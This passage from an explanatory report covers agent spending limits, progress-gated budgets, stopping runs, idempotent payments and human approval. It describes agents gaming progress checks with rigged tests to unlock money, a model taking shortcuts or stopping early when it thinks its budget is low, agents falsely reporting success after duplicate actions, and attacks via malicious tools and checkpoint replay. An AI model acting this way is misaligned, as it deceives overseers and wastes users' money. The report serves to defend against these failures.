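The runs with a rising limit could spend up to $0.16, 60% more than the others, and the trial had no group with a fixed limit of $0.16. A fixed limit of that size would have allowed every call that the rising limit allowed, so an agent that behaved the same way would have completed at least as many tasks. The extra successes are therefore evidence that $0.10 was too little, not that the progress condition helps agents finish.

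The advantage of a rising limit over a fixed $0.16 limit would be lower spending on stuck runs. The trial couldn't measure this, because the budget never stopped a run in the rising group. The possible saving was also small, because a run that made no progress could still spend the starting limit of $0.10, which was 89% of the average cost of a run in that group.

Prompt caching also affected the comparison. The researchers alternated which policy went first on each workflow, and the later run could read more of its input from the cache. Runs under the fixed limit succeeded on 4 of 12 workflows when they went first and 9 of 12 when they went second. Runs under the rising limit succeeded on 11 of 12 either way, so the difference with a warm cache was only two workflows. The fixed limit was so close to the work's actual cost that a change in cache prices could determine whether a run succeeded.

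A smaller trial used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 12 different workflows. With the rising limit, nine runs finished and the budget stopped none. When the researchers replayed the same recorded actions under a fixed $0.10 limit, seven finished and the budget stopped two.

All these tasks cost cents and had 10 to 12 milestones that software could check exactly. The researchers have not released their code or data, citing the risk of misuse. A more informative trial would use a mixture of healthy and stuck runs that cost dollars, and compare a limit fixed at the ceiling with one that rises to the ceiling as progress is verified.

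### Who may certify progress

Passing a progress check raises the agent's spending limit, so the agent has a reason to pass it even when the work is going badly. In the bug-fixing example, the agent writes the test that reproduces the bug. If the software checks only that this test fails on the original code, a test that always fails will raise the limit to $4. The agent could then rewrite the test so that it always passes, which would raise the limit to $7.

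The software can prevent the rewrite by keeping its own copy of the test from the first milestone and running that copy where the agent can't change it. The agent could still write a test that looks for a certain file and later create the file, so both checks would pass with the bug unfixed. A person or a judge model could review the test before it counts, but reviewers make mistakes, so the budget still needs a ceiling.

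In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, the program running the agent verified each milestone, and reports from the model or its tools could not release money. If tool reports counted, an attacker who controlled a tool could raise the victim's limit by falsely reporting that the agent had found seven of ten records. Independent checks don't remove this risk completely, because a malicious tool could supply the real records padded with useless text. The run would then pass its milestones at a higher cost, and only the ceiling would limit the loss.

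An honest agent's own report is also unreliable, because the agent often misjudges how much more budget it needs and whether it will succeed. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on four kinds of task, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every step how much more budget it would need, or whether success had become impossible. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. On real software bugs, the best model's predicted range contained the amount it still needed only 44% of the time. All five models underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated them.

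A model's report that it can't succeed is more useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run at the first such report would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking the model at every step would use some of the tokens saved.

The loss could be greater on long tasks. On successful runs, the models wrongly declared the task impossible in between 2.2% and 6.6% of their answers. If such errors were spread evenly and each one stopped the run, even the lower rate would end about 89% of healthy 100-step runs. An operator could instead review the run when an agent reports that its task is impossible. Either way, the operator can safely lower an agent's limit based on its own report, but should not raise it on that basis.

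The operator also has to decide who may change the limits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model provider, the company, the developer and the user can each set a limit, and the tightest one applies. Developers would define what counts as progress on a task, but they could not release more than the company had authorised.

### Work without clear milestones

An agent investigating a crash that happens once in a thousand runs may rule out five causes before it finds the real one. The program keeps crashing until then, so a check that only tests for the crash would show no progress until the end. The same can happen in research when an agent reads sources that turn out to be irrelevant or runs experiments that fail.

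Some of this work leaves evidence that software can check. If the agent claims that a component isn't responsible for the crash, the software can remove it and test whether the crash still occurs. But an agent can rule out irrelevant components indefinitely, so the operator has to limit how much money such results can release.

Other tasks have a score that can rise gradually, such as a program's speed. *CostAda*, the method in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026), uses this kind of score in searches for better programs. It gives more credit to improvements that cost less and adjusts the credit to the remaining budget. CostAda uses this credit to guide the search, but an operator could use the same measurement to release money. Random variation can look like a small improvement, so the software should repeat the measurement before releasing money. A search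 can also go a long time without improvement before a large gain, and a strict rule would stop it too soon.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives some idea of what is lost when a cutoff ends open-ended work early. Agents had up to 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into a cheap, reusable product, and 21 of 60 runs ended because they reached that limit. When the researchers repeated those 21 runs without the cutoff, some agents produced substantially better results. Most of the 60 results still fell short of what the underlying model could do when asked directly.

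Many of the weak results were not caused by the limit. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared its task complete and stopped early, so a larger budget would not have helped in those runs.

For tasks like these, an operator can set a larger starting budget based on how much past successful runs spent between visible advances. If some successful debugging runs spent $15 before anything measurable changed, a $2 starting limit would have stopped them. Once a run exceeds the usual range, a person can decide whether to increase its budget. If the operator doesn't know that range, a fixed limit is simpler and may work as well.

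### Telling the agent what is left

Software can enforce a rising limit without informing the agent. Many developers also tell the agent its remaining budget as guidance, hoping it will plan better.

Reminding an agent of its remaining budget can help if it gives up too soon. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents up to 100 calls to each tool. Without a reminder, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 searches per question and answered 12.6% of a set of hard questions correctly. Showing the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained after each tool result raised this to 14.6%.

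With the reminder and only 10 calls per tool, the agent scored 12.8%, about the same as with 100 calls and no reminder, at 31% lower cost. At the 10-call limit, adding the reminder improved accuracy but raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question. The gains are small, and the budget figures alone may not explain them, because the reminder came with instructions on how to use the budget.

A model that can see its remaining budget may still divide it badly. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems and one shared budget. Agents with tools could see how many actions remained, and the software blocked further problem-solving actions at zero. The researchers compared each result with the best division of the budget they could find afterwards, using the same model's separate attempts at each problem.

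The models fell short of that division in 71 of 72 comparisons. Some shortfall is inevitable, since no model could predict which problems it would solve. With a fifth of their usual resources, models most often missed a solvable problem because they had spent the budget on others, while with four fifths they more often stopped after partial progress.

The way a task is presented also affects how models manage a budget. *AllocBench* (2026) tested four models on rationing a budget over a stream of items, where waiting to see which kinds of item recurred led to better results. Each model waited more than 70% of the time when the task was an abstract game, but none waited more than 12% of the time when the same choice involved tools. In the tool version, the budget appeared in their output only when it was nearly gone.

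Training can make agents better at staying within a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small models their total and remaining budget at every step. Before training, the models struggled to finish within budget. Training that penalised exceeding the budget made them considerably better at this, including with budgets they had not seen before. Training that rewarded only success helped less, even though those models saw the same budget figures. The penalties that produced the most successes within budget were generally not the ones that best prevented models from exceeding it, so a trained agent still needs an enforced limit.

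### When the advice and the limit differ

Anthropic offers a feature that gives the model a running countdown of tokens, which *Task budgets* describes as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Anthropic enforces a maximum length only for each response, so the operator still needs a budget for the whole run.

The countdown also differs from the bill because it excludes repeated input. In the earlier pricing example, a run of 100 calls would use about 100,000 tokens of the countdown but process 5.15 million input tokens.

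An agent may cut corners if the budget it is advised to follow is too small. In June, Anthropic warned that a model given 20,000 tokens for a coding job lasting several hours might refuse it, reduce its scope or stop early. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes similar behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated the space left in its context window, and it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when its estimate was close to zero. Cognition worked around this by enabling a window of a million tokens and capping use at 200,000. These are a developer's observations of one older model, not a controlled experiment, but they show that the stated limit and the enforced one can differ.

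This matters for a rising limit because the starting amount is deliberately too small for the whole job. If the agent in the bug-fixing example learns only that it has $2, it may attempt a quick patch instead of a proper repair. The operator could tell it that the ceiling is $8 and that each stage has a lower limit. None of these experiments tested telling an agent about both limits, so an operator should compare results with and without this information.

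Changing Anthropic's task budget partway through a run causes a cache miss, which late in a long run could cost more than the extra budget released. Adding the new balance after the latest tool result, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids the miss because the earlier text stays unchanged.

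## Stopping, pausing and recovering a run

When a run sets off an alarm or reaches a limit, it may have half-edited files, sub-agents still running and a pending payment. Software can respond in several ways, from adding a note to the agent's context to ending its process. Harsher responses usually save more money but do more damage if the run was working normally.

| Response | What happens | Cost if the run was healthy |
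|---|---|---|
| Warn | The agent or its owner gets a message, and the run continues | Little, unless warnings pile up |
| Slow down | The software allows fewer calls per minute | Lost time |
| Refuse the next call | The agent gets an error instead of a reply | Work stops until someone raises the limit |
| Pause for approval | The run waits for a person's decision | Delay and someone's attention |
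| Return to a checkpoint | The software restores an earlier saved state | Repeated work, and perhaps repeated outside effects |
| End the process | The operating system stops the agent and its commands | Any unsaved work |

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false, so an uncertain alarm should trigger a response that is easy to reverse, such as a warning, a slowdown or a pause. Slowing a run gives someone time to look at it before it spends much more. An agent making four calls a minute at $1 each spends $120 in half an hour, but only $15 at one call every two minutes. A pause is safer, but if the prompt cache expires during it, the next call costs much more.

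When a run reaches a hard limit, the software can refuse the next call without judging whether the run is abnormal. It should end the process only if refusal isn't enough, as when a command hangs without calling the model. Alarms should generally get a gentle response, except when the agent is about to do something that nobody can undo. For example, even a doubtful alarm justifies delaying a large payment for a few minutes.

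### A warning at $300 and a block at $400

Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* describes a gateway with a two-level monthly spending limit on each engineer's access key. When a key's spending reaches $300 in a month, the gateway emails the account's administrators but keeps passing requests. At $400 it blocks the key until the next month, unless an administrator raises or removes the limit.

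The $100 gap gives people time to react, but how much time depends on the rate of spending. An engineer who spends $20 a working day takes five working days to spend $100. After its first 100 calls, the agent from the pricing example would spend that much in about 18 minutes if it ran without caching at four calls a minute. If the email went out at night, that run would continue until the block stopped it.

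Fastly's example also limits each key to 500 requests a minute, which could catch an agent that starts many sub-agents. For work where a few requests can use many tokens, Fastly suggests limiting tokens instead.

A blocked key stops all of an engineer's agents, so Fastly advises setting the hard stop at an amount worth interrupting someone over. Each run still needs its own smaller limit, as it does with a daily cap per person.

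### The order of a stop

1. **Block new calls.** The software refuses any further model calls, tool calls and sub-agents. This comes first because an agent that can still act may replace a sub-agent as soon as the software stops it.
2. **Deal with calls in flight.** The software waits a limited time for each reply, then cancels the call. Cancelling a file read does no harm, but a cancelled payment may still go through.
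3. **Stop the sub-agents.** The software repeats the first two steps for each sub-agent, then ends any commands that are still running.
4. **Save the state.** This includes the transcript, the files, the budget and a list of calls whose outcome is unknown. Ordinary software should do the saving, because a run with no budget left can't pay a model to write a summary.
5. **Record the cause.** The record names the alarm or limit, the value that triggered it, and the step.
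6. **Hand over.** A recovery routine can take cases it is able to settle with certainty, such as an interrupted test run. A person takes the rest.

A crash can skip all of these steps, so the record of outside actions must already exist when the crash happens. When Zhang's Agent libOS restarts after a crash, it checks unfinished actions before resuming any task and marks any task with an unknown outcome as needing attention.

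Ending a process on one machine may leave copies or scheduled jobs running elsewhere. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent workload its own identity. The operator can then revoke that identity's access without affecting other agents.

According to the article, a shutdown can disrupt services that depend on the AI system, and a company and its software vendor may disagree about who can order one. An operator should settle this in advance. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to halt them.

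### A payment request without a reply

Suppose an agent sends a request to pay a supplier $900, and its time limit ends the run before the reply arrives. The software's records fit three situations:

- The request never reached the payment service.
- The service made the payment, but the reply didn't arrive in time.
- The service is still processing the request and will make the payment later.

A blind retry, which resends the request without further information, works in the first situation but pays twice in the other two. Checking the list of past payments before retrying prevents the duplicate payment in the second situation, but it can't distinguish the third from the first until the payment appears on the list.

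In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents on this problem in 25,930 runs with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A ledger hidden from the agents recorded every action that took effect. The table gives results for the six strongest of nine recent models when told to do everything exactly once.

| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
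|---|---|
| Carried out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| Carried out, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| Still in progress, and carried out 90 seconds later | 56% |
| Delivered twice by the network | 74% |

Better models handle the first two faults better. One weaker model duplicated actions in 18% of those runs, and another did so in 47%. With the third fault, agents often checked, found nothing and sent the request again. Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, duplicated 25% of these actions.

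Li proves that when a request may be either lost or delayed, checking alone can't guarantee that an agent finishes the job without sending duplicates. An agent that always finishes must eventually resend a lost request. If a request is delayed for longer than the agent waits, the agent sees the same evidence as it would for a lost one, so it resends the request and causes a duplicate.

Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. With the fixed 90-second delay, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited up to an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

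### How a request key prevents a second payment

A request key, or idempotency key, is a unique label that the client attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result if it receives the key again. The agent's software can therefore repeat the $900 request with the same key in all three situations. If the first request never arrived, the second makes the payment. Otherwise, only one of them takes effect.

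When Li made every service accept keys, agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates after delayed requests came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when retrying, for example by adding "-retry1".

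Li's billing service accepted keys from the start, so the high duplicate rates came mainly from actions such as posts and emails. Across several faults, the strongest models duplicated only 1.5% of actions that accepted a key. Duplicate payments are therefore among the easier ones to prevent, provided the service supports keys and the software uses the same key when it retries.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. A retry in the next interval would get a new key and could pay again. Without the time interval, two intended payments of the same amount would share a key, and the second might be skipped. It is safer to create one key for each intended payment, save it before the first attempt, and overwrite any different key the model supplies later.

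Services may also discard keys. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that keeps them for 24 hours by default. If a run stops on Friday and resumes on Monday, retrying a payment with the correct key could result in paying twice, so the recovery routine must first check whether the payment went through.

Automatic retries are particularly risky if a service doesn't accept keys. Many client libraries repeat failed requests without involving the agent. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so their final reports are not a reliable way to detect the mistake.

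Checking an incomplete list of past actions can even lead to more duplicates than having no list. The strongest models duplicated 28% of actions when they could check an up-to-date list, because it didn't show requests still in progress. They duplicated 13% when the service had no list, and they usually asked a simulated human operator instead.

### Returning to a checkpoint

Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent's memory to an earlier point but doesn't undo what the agent has since done in the outside world. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent saved a checkpoint after a user approved a payment, then made the payment. When the agent resumed from that checkpoint, the payment appeared to be pending, so the agent paid again under the same approval. Software therefore has to keep a record of outside actions separate from the checkpoint and check that record before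 repeating any action.

When steps are safe to repeat, returning to a checkpoint can recover a run that has gone wrong. Dubey tested this on 120 runs, flagging wrong results with the deterministic checks described earlier and not the statistical monitor. For each of 55 wrong runs, the software went back to the last step that gathered facts and let the model continue from there. The table shows how recovery depended on what the model received.

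| Message after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None (resampling) | 16% |
| Name of the failed check, without values | 45% |
| General instruction to check the work again | 36% |
| The finding, including values | 36% |
| Instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Resampling gives the model another attempt without new information, so it measures how much a retry helps by chance alone. A message naming the failed check raised overall task success from 52% to 73%, added about one model call per run, and didn't turn any correct runs into failures. It was the only message whose advantage over resampling held up after Dubey corrected for testing several messages.

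The message with values included the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, yet it recovered no more failures than the name alone, so the gain doesn't seem to come from giving the model the answer. Pointing it to the right kind of mistake may be enough.

These were mostly wrong answers rather than runaway runs. In a separate test with 25 runs and five kinds of injected fault, retrying fixed only one kind, changes of goal, and it worked in four of those five cases. When the agent got stuck in a loop, the benefit came from stopping the run at step 10 instead of step 30.

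### Repair after a run has failed

Dubey's method intervenes before the agent delivers its answer. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead diagnoses a run after it has failed, then starts again. It links steps that depend on the same information and looks for unusual ones. A second language model identifies the probable cause and writes guidance for the next attempt. A record of fixed and unresolved errors carries over between attempts.

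They tried up to three reruns on each of 123 customer-service tasks that an agent using Qwen3.7-max had failed.

| Method | All 123 failed tasks | 83 banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 43% | 27% |
| Guidance at the start of each rerun | 60% | 47% |
| Guidance and reminders during the rerun | 69% | 59% |

The full method also used about 13% fewer tokens than blind retry, even counting the tokens used for diagnosis. These results aren't directly comparable with Dubey's, because the tasks and agents differed and AgentTether had up to three attempts.

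The reminders helped because agents stopped following the initial guidance. When agents received guidance only at the start, 71% of reruns still followed it at step 5, but fewer than half did after step 13. Zhao and colleagues therefore had the software add corrections to tool results when the agent drifted. The software spaced out these corrections and chose the least disruptive one available.

Too many corrections can still do harm. On banking tasks, reminders fixed 13 runs that guidance alone had not, but broke three that guidance alone had fixed. The 13 runs averaged 11 interventions each, and the three averaged 29. In those three, repeated warnings about a necessary action could lead the agent to revise its plan instead of carrying it out.

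The bank was simulated, so failed runs left no real transfers behind, and the benchmark identified which runs had failed.

### What a person can decide

When software can't settle a case, it has to ask a person, which takes time and doesn't always prevent a mistake. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

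The 34 people who had to approve every action each spent about 142 seconds on approvals, or eight seconds per action. They still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. At eight seconds per action, approving every step of a 500-step run would take over an hour. Waiting for people to respond could make the delay much longer. Ten requests that each go unanswered for 15 minutes would add two and a half hours.

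People weren't more careful when they received fewer requests. In a second group, a model allowed some actions itself and referred ten to people for approval, including all seven excessive ones. People approved 46% of those seven. A third group set their own rules in advance but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received about 11 requests each and approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw.

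Yan assigned some of the third group separately, so the comparison with that group wasn't fully randomized. People may also have approved some extra actions because they found them useful, and nothing real was at stake. The sessions were too short to show how fatigue builds up.

Reports from real use give some evidence that users tire of approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, which some do to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever that script contains to run.

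According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial agents show only a raw command on one line. Some agents instead ask the user to approve a whole plan, which reduces interruptions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action may not itself contain the information needed to judge it. Exporting a customer list may look harmless until the reviewer sees that the agent's next step is to email it outside the company.

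A reviewer asked to approve more spending should see, for example, that the run has spent its $8 budget, passed two of three milestones and needs another $3, along with any outside actions whose outcome is unknown. The approval should apply only to the exact action shown. Zhang's runtime checks the action's details again when a run resumes, so an agent can't get approval for a $90 payment and then make one for $900.

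### When the monitor or the meter fails

The controls can also fail. If the software that counts spending goes down, the operator can let agents continue without protection (failing open) or stop them all (failing closed). Failing open keeps the service available, while failing closed makes the counting software a single point of failure for every agent.

Suppose a central meter goes down for an hour while 200 agents are working, two of which are runaways spending $3 a minute. Letting them all continue wastes $360. Stopping them all avoids that waste but leaves 198 healthy agents idle. As a compromise, each agent's machine could enforce a temporary allowance of $5. The runaways would then waste at most $10, and total spending during the outage couldn't exceed $1,000.

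If the monitor alone fails, ordinary work can continue under the hard budget, but tools with serious outside effects should stop when their own check is unavailable. Yan's permission software instead asks the user whenever its classifier fails, returns an invalid answer or has low confidence.

That fallback works only when the software detects the problem. In a test of rules that banned a whole type of action, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised the share of harmless tools interrupted from 4% to 7%. The classifier was confident about the tools it still missed, so those cases were not sent to the user. A meter that wrongly reports every call as free also gives no sign of failure.

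Operators can check whether a budget limit has silently failed by regularly starting a harmless test run that is certain to exceed a tiny budget. If nothing stops the run, the limit isn't working. Time-limited credentials are another safeguard, and Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them for agents, according to IT Brew. If the budget software has to renew those credentials every ten minutes, an agent loses access within ten minutes of that software going down.
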